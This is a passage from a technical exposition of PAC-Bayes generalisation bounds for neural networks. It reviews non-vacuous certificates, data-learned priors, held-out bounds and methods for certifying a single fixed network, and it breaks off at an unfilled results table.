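Dziugaite and Roy then searched for a good posterior, starting from the trained weights. Gradient descent can't minimise the binary-kl certificate directly, because most tiny changes to the weights leave the number of errors unchanged, so the error count has no useful slope. They replaced the error count with the logistic loss, a smooth function that they scaled so that it is never below the 0–1 loss. They also replaced the inverted binary kl with the square-root form, which still has a useful slope when the bound is above 1. At each of 200,000 steps, the algorithm drew one random perturbation of the weights, computed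 the loss of the perturbed network, and adjusted the means, the noise levels and τ to lower the sum of the loss and the penalty.

A union bound makes it possible to adjust τ even though the prior must not depend on the data. Before looking at the data, they fixed an infinite list of candidates for the prior's variance, 0.1 × exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, each about 1% smaller than the one before. Candidate j gets a share 6/(π²j²) of the permitted failure probability δ, and these shares sum to 1. The bound then holds for every candidate at once, with 2 ln j + ln(π²/6) added to the KL divergence. The search started from a variance of e⁻⁶ (a standard deviation of about 0.05), where j is about 370 and the added term is about 12. After the search, they rounded τ² to a value on the list.

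The empirical risk r(Q) averages over infinitely many settings of the weights, so it cannot be computed exactly. Dziugaite and Roy estimated it by drawing 150,000 networks from Q and averaging their training errors. They then got an upper limit by inverting the binary kl with ln(2/δ′)/150,000 on the right-hand side, where δ′ = 0.01 is the allowed probability that r(Q) exceeds the limit. The limit is only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points above the estimate. This method works for any posterior that can be sampled.

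A second inversion gives the certificate. For the network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the limit on r(Q) is 2.8% and the KL divergence is 5,144. Dziugaite and Roy used the older version of the binary-kl bound, with ln(n/δ) and n − 1, and δ = 0.025. With a price of 12 for the choice of τ, the right-hand side is

(5,144 + 12 + 14.6) / 54,999 ≈ 0.094,

and the largest p for which kl(0.028‖p) is at most 0.094 is 16.1%. The square-root form would have given 24.5%. The certificate holds with probability at least 96.5%, since the two failure probabilities add up to 3.5%.

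### What the numbers show

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Trained network: training / test error | Random network: training / test error | KL divergence | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 0.1% / 1.8% | 2.8% / 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.2% / 1.8% | 2.7% / 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 0.0% / 1.5% | 2.7% / 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 0.0% / 1.6% | 2.8% / 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
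| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.0% / 1.5% | 2.9% / 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.0% / 1.3% | 2.7% / 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.7% / 50.8% | 11.2% / 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

With true labels, every certificate is well below the 50% error rate of random guessing, whereas the VC bounds for these networks are vacuous. The certificates grow slowly with the size of the network. Going from two layers of 300 units each to two layers of 1,200 units each increases the number of parameters more than sevenfold, but it increases the KL divergence by 48% and the certificate by about five percentage points.

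The last row tests whether the bound distinguishes learning from memorising, which bounds based only on the model class cannot do. The KL divergence is about 40 times larger for random labels, because the weights had to move further and could tolerate less noise. In the square-root form, the penalty alone is 135%, while inverting the binary kl would give a bound of about 99%.

The PAC-Bayes bounds are poor guarantees for practical use. Bounds computed from held-out images were around 3%, and the PAC-Bayes bounds are five to seven times larger. They also apply to the random network produced by the search, whose test error is about twice that of the original network. Dziugaite and Roy checked how far the search had moved the weights. For true labels, the original network was closer to the centre of Q than any of 10,000 networks drawn from Q, so it lies well inside the region that Q covers,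 but the guarantee still does not extend to it.

### How much of the result comes from flatness

The procedure combines several components, and the published certificates do not show which of them matters. Pitas (2019) separated their effects in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, using MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, each with ten classes and with the classes merged into five or two. Pitas kept the posterior's mean at the trained weights and compared three set-ups: a prior centred at zero, a prior centred at the random initialisation, and the second prior with a separately optimised noise level for each weight.

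On MNIST, most of the improvement in Pitas's bounds came from centring the prior at the initialisation instead of at zero. This made the bounds non-vacuous even when every weight had the same amount of noise, and optimising each weight's noise level separately tightened them little or not at all. On CIFAR-10, the bounds were vacuous in every set-up.

This makes the 2017 result weaker evidence that training finds flat minima. The short distance between initial and trained weights seems to explain more of the result than detailed modelling of the flat directions does. Pitas also points out that a search that moves the mean, as Dziugaite and Roy's does, measures the flatness of a different minimum from the one training found. Separate noise levels may have failed to help partly because of poor optimisation, but Pitas's analysis also points to a limit of independent noise and suggests letting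 the noise in different weights be correlated.

The initialisation is a better centre for the prior than zero because hidden units within a layer are interchangeable. Swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent arrangements. A prior centred at zero gives all of them equal weight, while Q is concentrated around one. Dziugaite and Roy prove that spreading Q over the arrangements too would lower the divergence from such a prior by at most the logarithm of their number, which is about 3,240 here. But computing the divergence for a mixture of that many Gaussians is infeasible. Centring the prior at the random initialisation avoids this computation, since the initialisation already singles out one arrangement and training is unlikely to swap the units.

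Even with a good centre, both parts of the KL divergence are sums over all the weights. Harder tasks tend to move the weights further from the centre and allow less noise, and larger networks add more terms to the sums. A popular remedy is to learn the prior's centre from part of the data, which the next section covers. Two recent proposals keep the prior fixed in advance and aim to change how the weights contribute to the divergence.

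### Removing the rescaling symmetry

Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply all the weights coming into such a unit by a positive number a, and divide all the outgoing weights by a, the network computes the same function, but the KL divergence can change enormously. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with a single hidden unit, where the divergence grows like a².

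They prove that removing this redundancy preserves the guarantee. The generalisation gap depends only on the function that a network computes, so the change-of-measure step still works if we describe each network in a way that ignores rescaling. The resulting bound is never worse than the original, because applying the same transformation to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them (the data-processing inequality).

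The ideal version is too hard to compute because it involves products of weights along paths through the network, and these products are neither Gaussian nor independent. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore look for the single best set of scale factors, one for each hidden unit. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, they prove that the best set is unique and that a simple algorithm that updates one unit at a time converges to it.

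They tested this on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and on a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its previous value and the bounds to about half, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. They count any bound below 100% as non-vacuous, although guessing among ten classes already gives an error rate of 90%.

The gain from rescaling also depends on the initial standard deviations of the prior and the posterior noise. On MNIST these were 1 and 0.03, so the noise added about 3.0 per weight to the KL divergence. For a hidden unit with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 raises their noise to 0.3 and lowers each one's contribution to 0.75, while only the 10 outgoing weights contribute more. The unit's total noise contribution falls from about 2,390 to 640, close to the fourfold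 reduction in the experiments. But a prior with a standard deviation of 0.05, where Dziugaite and Roy began their search, would lower the contribution to 0.19 per weight without rescaling.

Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from correcting a badly scaled prior. A result on whole model classes supports this. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) bounds the number of functions needed to approximate every network in a class to within ε. Without symmetries, the bound grows like ε^(−S), and accounting for rescaling only reduces the exponent from S to S − H. If S counts the weights and H the hidden units, that removes 600 of 471,000 dimensions for the smallest one-layer network in the table. The theorem of Rouchouse and colleagues is sound and takes little work to apply. However, their convergence proof covers priors centred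 at zero, and their experiments do not show how much rescaling would help with a well-scaled prior centred at the initialisation.

### Dirichlet-process priors

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, October 2026) makes a more radical proposal, but its proof has a gap, so the certificates it reports are not valid guarantees. They range from 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks on ten-class MNIST, the largest with 4.2 million parameters. If valid, they would be far better than the certificates of 2017, which were for an easier version of the task.

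This approach places the prior on possible data distributions instead of on weights. A *Dirichlet process* is a probability distribution over probability distributions. Its base distribution is the initial guess about the data, and its concentration parameter sets how firmly to hold that guess. After n observations, the posterior is another Dirichlet process, whose base distribution mixes the initial guess with the observed examples. A training algorithm maps any data distribution to a set of weights, so the prior and posterior over data distributions induce a prior and posterior over weights. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the posterior and prior over weights is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes, and this upper bound does not depend on the number of weights.

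This part of the argument is correct but doesn't yield a usable number, because the divergence between the Dirichlet processes is infinite when the base distribution is smooth. Every source drawn from the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training examples, while a source drawn from the prior almost surely gives them none. Vashishtha's theorem replaces this divergence with a finite one by dividing the data space into cells and comparing only the cells' probabilities. But grouping data into cells can only lower a KL divergence, so the replacement is a lower bound on a quantity that the proof needs to bound from above.

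The problem is obvious when a single cell contains the whole space. That cell always has probability 1, so the divergence is 0 for every learner. With 60,000 examples, the formula would then guarantee that any network's risk is within 0.9 percentage points of its training error.

The experiments have the same flaw. In all six rows of Vashishtha's MNIST results, the certificate equals the training error plus 8.70 percentage points, whether the model is a linear classifier or the largest network. The cells divide the images without regard to their labels, so the penalty would still be 8.70 points if the labels were random. A network that had memorised 60,000 random labels would get a certificate of about 9%, though its true error rate would be 90%.

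The comparison with earlier methods is misleading too. Vashishtha reports weight-space bounds of 148% to 947% for the five larger networks, but these use a prior centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1, and noise that was not optimised to tighten the bound. The bound for the 601,000-parameter network is 357.5%, whereas Dziugaite and Roy's procedure gave bounds below 23% for networks of up to 2.4 million parameters on the two-class task.

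## Priors learned from part of the data

The 2017 certificates of 16% to 22% used a prior centred at the random initial weights. Centring the prior near the final trained weights would lower the KL divergence, but finding a centre near them takes data, and the prior must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. The usual solution is to split the sample, learning the prior from one part and computing the bound on the other.

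### Splitting the sample

The learner sets aside a fraction α of the n examples, trains a network on them, and centres a Gaussian prior P₁ on the resulting weights. It then trains the posterior Q on all n examples, usually starting from the prior. The empirical risk in the bound, r₂(Q), is the average loss on the (1 − α)n examples that the prior did not see. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, write out the binary-kl bound for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

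kl(r₂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√((1 − α)n)/δ)) / ((1 − α)n).

This is valid because the ordinary theorem applies once the first part of the sample is held fixed. P₁ is then fixed too, and the second part is an independent sample that played no role in choosing it. The bound fails with probability at most δ whatever the first part is, and therefore with probability at most δ overall. Q may depend on both parts because the theorem covers every posterior.

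Learning the prior from part of the data leaves fewer examples for the bound. In the earlier worked example, with 60,000 examples, a training error of 3% and a KL divergence of 5,000, the certificate was 15.4%. If half the data goes to the prior, the KL divergence has to fall to about 2,500 to keep the certificate at 15.4%. If the KL divergence falls to 100, the certificate is 4.7%.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*, learn a prior without splitting the data. They train it on the whole sample with a method that limits the influence of any one example, but this loosens the bound. On MNIST they certified an error of 21% for a predictor with a test error of 12%, and only 65% for one with a test error of 6%. Alquier describes another method, due to Catoni, that starts from a prior favouring models with low true risk. Nobody can compute that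 prior, but it does not depend on the sample, and one can bound the divergence from it. This improves the theoretical rates, though Alquier knew of no application to neural networks. Splitting is simpler and has spread beyond classifiers. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) uses priors learned this way for networks that sample structured objects.

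### When a learned prior beats every fixed one

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) show in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that a prior learned from part of the sample can beat even the best data-free prior. For a given training method, the data-free prior that minimises the linear form on average is the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. This prior can't be computed in practice because it depends on the unknown distribution that generates the data.

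Let K₀ be the average KL divergence from the ideal data-free prior, and K₁ the average divergence from the ideal prior that has seen a randomly chosen fraction α of the examples. The learned prior gives the better linear bound exactly when

K₁ < (1 − α)K₀ − α ln(1/δ).

So a prior that sees half the data must more than halve the divergence. If every example had the same influence on the final weights, seeing half of them would remove at most half of the divergence, and splitting would gain nothing over the ideal data-free prior. It pays when some examples matter more than others and the prior gets to see those. (If the learner picks them on purpose, the condition also needs a term for how much harder the remaining examples are than the whole sample.)

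Their example is a linear classifier trained on 100 data points. Many of its inputs are pure noise, and the step sizes shrink during training, so the early data points leave the most noise in the weights. For suitable constants, every data-free prior gives an average bound above 1, while a prior learned from the first 24 data points gives one below 0.15.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a network's weights on one small batch of examples at a time, and its early steps strongly influence the result. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore ran it twice from the same initial weights and with the same batches at the start, once on the full sample and once on only the first αn examples. They centred the prior on the weights from the second run and used a Gaussian centred on the weights from the first as the posterior. Their best error bound on MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the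 best bound previously published for an ordinarily trained network. Longer training lowered the training error but loosened the bound, apparently because the last stretch of training moves the weights in ways that the first αn examples do not predict.

### Training on the bound itself

Tighter certificates come from choosing Q to minimise the bound instead of centring it on whatever SGD finds. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, compared three such training objectives. Write r for the empirical risk and c for the right-hand side of the binary-kl bound:

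- f_classic = r + √(c/2)
- f_quad = (√(r + c/2) + √(c/2))²
- f_lambda = r/(1 − λ/2) + c/(λ(1 − λ/2)), with λ between 0 and 2 adjusted during training

The first is the square-root form. The other two replace Pinsker's inequality with kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which is sharper when the risk p is below 1/4. During training, r is the log loss instead of the error rate, with any probability below 0.00001 raised to that value and the loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The final certificate uses the error rate and the inverted binary kl, and holds with probability 96.5%.

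The table gives the objective with the best certificate for each task, which was f_quad on MNIST and f_classic on CIFAR-10. Both tasks have ten classes.

| Data and network | Data used for the prior | Certificate | Test error, random predictor | Test error, prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
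| MNIST, convolutional | none | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 29.0% | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 70% | 23.8% | 21.6% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |

Dziugaite and colleagues got similar results on MNIST with the same fully connected architecture. Their certificate was 30.3% with a data-free prior (test error 11.6%) and 3.1% with a prior trained on 70% of the data (test error 2.2%). They report that they could not reproduce a 2019 preprint's certificate of 2.3% with a data-free prior. On CIFAR-10 they certified about 23% for a 20-layer network whose random predictor had an error of about 20%.

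These certificates are close enough to the test errors to be useful. But wherever the prior is learned, the last two columns of the table are nearly identical. The posterior barely improves on the network trained in the first stage, and on CIFAR-10 it is sometimes slightly worse. The posterior can do better if a looser bound is acceptable. With f_lambda, the test error of the 9-layer network with a 50% split fell from 25.2% to 23.1%, but its certificate rose to 37.3%.

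### Newer certificates with data-free priors

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, leave out learned priors because, they argue, on harder tasks the approach amounts to an ordinary train-test split with a PAC-Bayes analysis added. They instead try to improve the certificates obtained with data-free priors.

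They worked out the slope of the inverted binary kl so that training can minimize the exact bound rather than a looser formula. They also estimated, during training, how many errors correspond to a given log loss, which lets the objective target the error rate. One of their explicit bounds, r + c + √(2rc), is the formula that Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derived in 2023.

On MNIST, with a fully connected network, the f_quad objective gave a certificate of 42.5% in their experiments, and the new explicit bound gave 33.5%. Targeting the error rate brought the exact bound to 32.5%. Once they also tuned the weight on the KL term, all three objectives reached 31.5%, almost exactly what Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported five years earlier. The main gain on MNIST is therefore less tuning.

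On CIFAR-10, the new method certified errors of 73.8% to 75.8% for networks of four and five layers, where f_quad gave 82% or more. García-Pérez and colleagues call these the first non-vacuous certificates for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but that is true only among bounds that put noise on every weight and use a data-free prior. Bounds for larger networks were still vacuous. The certified error with a learned prior was 16.7%, which shows how much training the prior on data tightened the bound.

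### The held-out bound

A learner that trains its prior on only some of the examples could use the rest to test the network it already has, without learning a posterior. The resulting guarantee has no KL divergence term.

Take a network with risk R, trained without the m held-out examples. The number of errors it makes on them is the number of heads in m independent coin flips with bias R. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality applied to exp(−s × errors) gives

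Pr(error rate ≤ q) ≤ [exp(sq)(1 − R + R exp(−s))]^m.

For q below R, the best choice is exp(−s) = q(1 − R)/(R(1 − q)), which turns the right-hand side into exp(−m kl(q‖R)). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the held-out error rate r_h satisfies

kl(r_h‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m whenever r_h is below R.

Inverting the binary kl gives the *held-out bound*. Pinsker's inequality gives the simpler version R ≤ r_h + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), the same formula as for the exam threshold fixed in advance.

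With 10,000 held-out examples, an error of 2% and δ = 0.05, the simple version of the bound gives 0.02 + √(3.00/20,000) ≈ 3.2%, and the binary-kl version gives 2.4%.

For the same error on the same 10,000 examples, a PAC-Bayes bound is looser than the held-out bound even when the posterior equals the prior and the KL divergence is zero, because it contains ln(2√m/δ) instead of ln(1/δ). A 2% error then gives a certificate of 2.6%, or 3.0% if the KL divergence is 10. To match the held-out bound at a divergence of 10, the second stage of training would have to cut the error on those examples from 2% to 1.5%.

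In published experiments, a PAC-Bayes certificate with a learned prior is rarely tighter than a held-out bound. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) took 14 such certificates and estimated the held-out bound for the network at each prior's centre, assuming that its error on the remaining data equalled its test error. The held-out bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the held-out bound was 1.2% and the PAC-Bayes certificate 1.6%. For the 15-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a 70% split, they were 15.6% and 16.7%. The exception was the Electricity data set, where the held-out bound was 22.9% and the PAC-Bayes certificate 22.3%. The held-out bound also covers a single network with fixed weights, which is what people normally deploy, rather than a random predictor.

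Both CIFAR-10 figures need correcting. Picard-Weibel and colleagues assumed 18,000 held-out images, but a 70% split leaves 15,000, which raises 15.6% to 15.7%. The PAC-Bayes certificate of 16.7% also appears to be too low. It matches the training error and KL/n that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report for this network only if n is 50,000, the full training set, which makes the KL divergence about 15. With the same divergence and n = 15,000, the certificate is about 17.6%, so correcting both figures widens the gap between them.

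### What the KL term adds

Defenders of learned priors reply first that the posterior can train on every example, whereas a network with a held-out bound cannot train on the examples it holds out. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this "self-certified learning" and present it as a way to avoid setting data aside. It could help when data are scarce, but it helps little in their own experiments, because the objectives that give tight certificates keep the posterior so close to the prior that the extra data hardly change the predictions.

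The other reply is that these bounds aid understanding. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that someone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and hold out a small part. But they argue that a held-out bound shows only that a network generalises, while the KL term measures something about how it learned, namely how well an early part of the data predicts the final weights. Their SGD experiments support this. Once the prior was trained on about 40% of the sample, its centre was as close to the final weights as one computed with additional fresh data, so that 40% already determined most of what could be predicted about the end of training.

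This reply is convincing for those experiments, which gave a certificate of 11% with Q centred on the weights found by ordinary training. The reply doesn't apply to the certificates of 2% or 3%, where Q was chosen to stay near the prior, so the KL divergence is small by design.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also prove a limit on what the KL term can explain. For the linear form, inserting the Gibbs posterior gives the smallest possible bound:

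−(1/λ) ln E_P[exp(−λ r(h))] + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/8n.

This expression depends on the models only through how much weight the prior gives to each level of training error. They show that the same is true of most PAC-Bayes bounds. A good certificate therefore requires a prior that already gives enough weight to accurate networks, and the bound does not explain why the prior does so. A learned prior does so because a network trained on the first part of the data did well on the second, which is the fact that needed explaining.

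They estimate that certifying a 1.5% error on 60,000 examples takes a prior weight of at least 5 × 10⁻¹² on networks with training error below about 1.7%. That figure depends heavily on using the linear form of the bound. Under the binary-kl bound, a posterior with no training errors could have a KL divergence of nearly 900 and still certify the same error, so a prior weight of e⁻⁹⁰⁰ on networks with no training errors would be almost enough. A data-free prior could therefore work with much less weight on the right networks than they estimate, if someone can find one that favours those networks enough.

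## Guarantees for a single fixed network

Apart from the held-out bound, the certificates so far cover a random predictor, not the single fixed network that people usually deploy. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs a single, consistent answer. *Derandomisation* turns a guarantee for the random predictor into one for a fixed model.

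Simply removing the noise from Q doesn't work with a Gaussian prior, because the KL divergence becomes infinite. (A prior based on description length avoids the problem, as the next section explains.)

Leblanc and Germain start from an identity that shows what is missing. For a fixed model h, let a be the random predictor's error rate on the inputs that h gets right, and b its error rate on the inputs that h gets wrong. Then R(Q) = (1 − R(h)) a + R(h) b, and therefore

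R(h) = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a) whenever a and b differ.

A small R(Q) doesn't guarantee that h has a small risk if b could be small too. Dziugaite and Roy certified a risk of at most 16.1% for their random predictor. If the noisy networks repeated only a fifth of the original network's mistakes, the original network could still have a risk of 80%. In practice b is probably much higher, but a guarantee for h requires a proven lower bound on b. Estimating b from the training set is hard because a well-trained network makes hardly any training errors. The estimate also has to account for h having been trained on the same data.

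### Margins

The *margin* of a network on an example is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. If the margin is negative, the network misclassifies the example. If the margin is positive and noise in the weights changes each score by less than half the margin, the correct class still has the highest score.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, turn this into a guarantee for a network with fixed weights w. They fix a margin γ > 0 and centre Q on w, with so little noise that at least half of the draws move every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. They then discard the other draws. For each remaining noisy network, the margin on any input is within γ/2 of the original. This has two consequences:

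- Wherever the fixed network makes an error, the noisy network has a margin below γ/2.
- Wherever the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the fixed network has a margin below γ.

A PAC-Bayes bound for the loss "margin at most γ/2" connects the two. Discarding up to half of the draws raises the KL divergence to at most 2(KL(Q‖P) + 1). With the square-root form, the result is

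R(w) ≤ r_γ(w) + √( (2KL(Q‖P) + 2 + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where r_γ(w) is the fraction of training examples on which the fixed network's margin is at most γ. (Neyshabur and colleagues use an older form of the theorem, which makes the penalty about four times larger.) A causal method in a later section uses the same argument.

The remaining question is how much noise the network can tolerate. The *spectral norm* ‖W_i‖ of layer i's weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Later layers can amplify noise added in one layer, at worst by the product of their spectral norms. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that if the noise matrix U_i in each of L layers has a spectral norm of at most ‖W_i‖/L, the output moves by at most

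e B (∏ ‖W_i‖) Σ ‖U_i‖/‖W_i‖,

where B is the greatest length of an input vector. They choose the largest noise level that this formula allows and use a prior centred at zero. For a network with at most H units per layer, the penalty is then of order

√( [B² L² H ln(LH) (∏ ‖W_i‖²) Σ (‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖²) + ln(Ln/δ)] / (γ² n) ),

where ‖W_i‖_F² is the sum of the layer's squared weights. The penalty is small for a network with large margins and layers that stretch their inputs little.

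The margin bound is enormous for real networks. The smallest case in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments has one hidden layer of 600 units and 55,000 examples. Even if B²∏‖W_i‖²/γ² were only 1, near the smallest value at which any example can have a margin of γ, and the sum over the two layers were at its minimum of 2, the constants from the proof would give a KL divergence of about 36 million and a penalty of about 100, or 10,000%. For the same architecture, Dziugaite and Roy's search found a posterior with a KL divergence of 5,144. They measured the effect of noise on the actual training images, while the margin argument has to cover the worst input and the worst direction of noise in every layer.

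Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the numerical approach gives much tighter bounds. A 2019 meta-review from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called their bound completely vacuous for standard networks and concluded that it did not yet explain anything. Later norm-based bounds have the same problem. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) reports values for a 2023 bound of about 3 × 10⁸% on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹% on CIFAR-10.

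*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) improves the choice of noise by looking for the Gaussian noise that minimises the KL divergence while keeping the scores within γ/4, rather than giving every weight the same amount. A "sensitivity matrix" describes how strongly perturbations in different directions affect the output. Different assumptions about this matrix, for example that it is diagonal or has the repeating structure of a convolution, give different bounds, and several earlier results are special cases. The new bounds are comparable to the old ones or tighter, but they still require the noise to be harmless on every possible input, so they are unlikely to close a gap of this size.

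Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, give a guarantee for the network at the centre of Q without using margins. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the loss at the centre can exceed the average loss under Q, and the guarantee for Q doesn't carry over directly. The paper therefore compares the central network's loss with the average loss under Q, once on the training data and once on new data. The difference between these two comparisons is exactly what derandomisation adds to the guarantee. For smooth losses, the paper bounds this difference by terms that depend on how flat the network's scores are around the centre and that vanish as n grows. The theory covers losses used in training but not the error rate, which jumps when the predicted class changes.

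### Majority votes

For the majority vote over Q, we know something about b without any data. The vote predicts the class that has the most posterior weight behind it. If it is wrong, the correct class has at most half of the weight, so a model drawn from Q is wrong on that input with probability at least 1/2. Putting b ≥ 1/2 and a ≥ 0 into the identity gives

R(vote) ≤ 2R(Q).

In the exam problem, the random predictor predicted a pass in 60% of draws for a student with an average of 60. The vote always predicts a pass for that student.

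The factor of two doesn't account for the main benefit of voting, which is that models with different weaknesses correct each other's errors. Suppose three equally weighted models each err on a different 10% of inputs. The random predictor's risk is 10% and the vote is never wrong, but the factor-of-two bound is 20%. The *second-order bound* is four times the probability that two models drawn independently from Q err on the same input. Here, both err only if the input is among the 30% that some model gets wrong and both draws pick that model. The probability of this is 0.3 × 1/9 ≈ 3.3%, so the bound is 13.3%. The *C-bound*, which also uses the average error rate, gives 12.7%.

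These refinements require estimates of more complicated quantities, and in practice the estimation can loosen the bound by more than the refinements tighten it. When Leblanc and Germain trained votes to minimise several such bounds, the certificate on ADULT was 46.9% with the factor-of-two bound, 52.9% with the second-order bound and 74.5% with the C-bound.

Their own method computes a better lower limit on b from the voting weights. With three equal weights, a wrong vote requires at least two wrong models, so b is at least 2/3 and the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. In general, the limit is the smallest total weight of any group of voters that holds at least half the weight. The resulting certificate on ADULT was 23.2%, about half of the factor-two certificate. However, the limit is best when a few voters dominate, and the method adjusts the weights after training to make them dominate, which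 can remove much of the benefit of voting. On CODRNA, the certificate fell from 40.2% to 24.7%, but the test error rose from 12.0% to 23.6%.

For neural networks with Gaussian posteriors, the vote is over infinitely many networks, so approximating it means running many of them for each prediction. Doubling Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% bound would give the vote an error bound of 32.2%, below the 50% error of guessing. For a linear classifier, the vote agrees with the single classifier at the centre of Q because the noise is symmetric. But a deep network's output is not linear in its weights, so the vote's bound doesn't cover the network at the centre.

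### One draw from the posterior

Another option is to draw one set of weights from Q and keep it for every prediction. A *disintegrated* PAC-Bayes bound covers that single draw. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h from Q,

kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ( ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

This is the binary-kl bound without the averages over Q. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to two works from 2007, including Catoni's monograph, and the general theorem to Rivasplata and colleagues in 2020.

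The proof is even shorter than that of the ordinary theorem. Consider the quantity

(P(h)/Q(h)) exp(n kl(r(h)‖R(h))).

Averaging the quantity over h drawn from Q multiplies it by Q(h), which cancels the denominator and leaves an average over the prior. By Maurer's result, this average is at most 2√n when also taken over samples. Markov's inequality then implies that the quantity is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

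The average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over draws from Q is KL(Q‖P), so the complexity term for a single drawn network is about the same as for the random predictor, though it varies between draws. When the prior and posterior have the same Gaussian noise level, the standard deviation of this logarithm is √(2KL(Q‖P)), which is 100 in the earlier worked example, where the KL divergence is 5,000. A draw two standard deviations above average would raise the certificate from 15.4% to 15.7%, if the training error stayed at 3%.

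The more serious drawback, explained in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021), is that a disintegrated bound covers only the posterior that one fixed algorithm computes from the sample, whereas the ordinary theorem holds for every Q at once. A learner who tries ten training methods, or makes ten draws and keeps the best network, has to divide δ among the attempts. This adds only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the numerator, but the list of attempts must be fixed in advance.

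The same work gives a version in which a Rényi divergence of order λ > 1 replaces the logarithm. This divergence depends on the whole of Q, so the penalty no longer varies with the draw. For Gaussians with equal noise, it is λ times the KL divergence. With λ = 2, the certificate in the worked example would rise to about 23%. A λ closer to 1 makes this increase smaller but enlarges the term that depends on δ. According to *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024), the version with the logarithm has the advantage of depending only on the model drawn and the data.

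A disintegrated bound certifies a fixed network, but that network has noise in its weights. Dziugaite and Roy's noisy networks made about twice as many test errors as the original network, and drawing just one of them doesn't remove the extra errors. Bastian and colleagues reduce this disadvantage by drawing the voting weights of an ensemble instead of a single model. This gives one fixed majority vote whose error is bounded directly, without the factor of two that comes from bounding it through the average error of the voters.

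### Certifying a network through a simpler one

Bazinet and colleagues leave the deployed network f as it is and certify a second network h, the *surrogate*. If f makes an error, either h makes an error too or the two networks give different answers. Therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr(f and h disagree).

Any valid bound can limit the first term. The second term doesn't involve the correct labels, so unlabelled examples are enough to estimate it, provided neither network trained on them. The number of disagreements on m such examples follows a binomial distribution, so an exact calculation gives an upper limit on the term. The argument holds for f of any size, however it was trained.

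The target networks were a small convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.5%, and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.8%. About 10,800 MNIST training images and about 9,000 CIFAR-10 training images were set aside to measure disagreement. The certificates hold with probability 99%.

| Surrogate | Certificate for the MNIST target | Certificate for the CIFAR-10 target |
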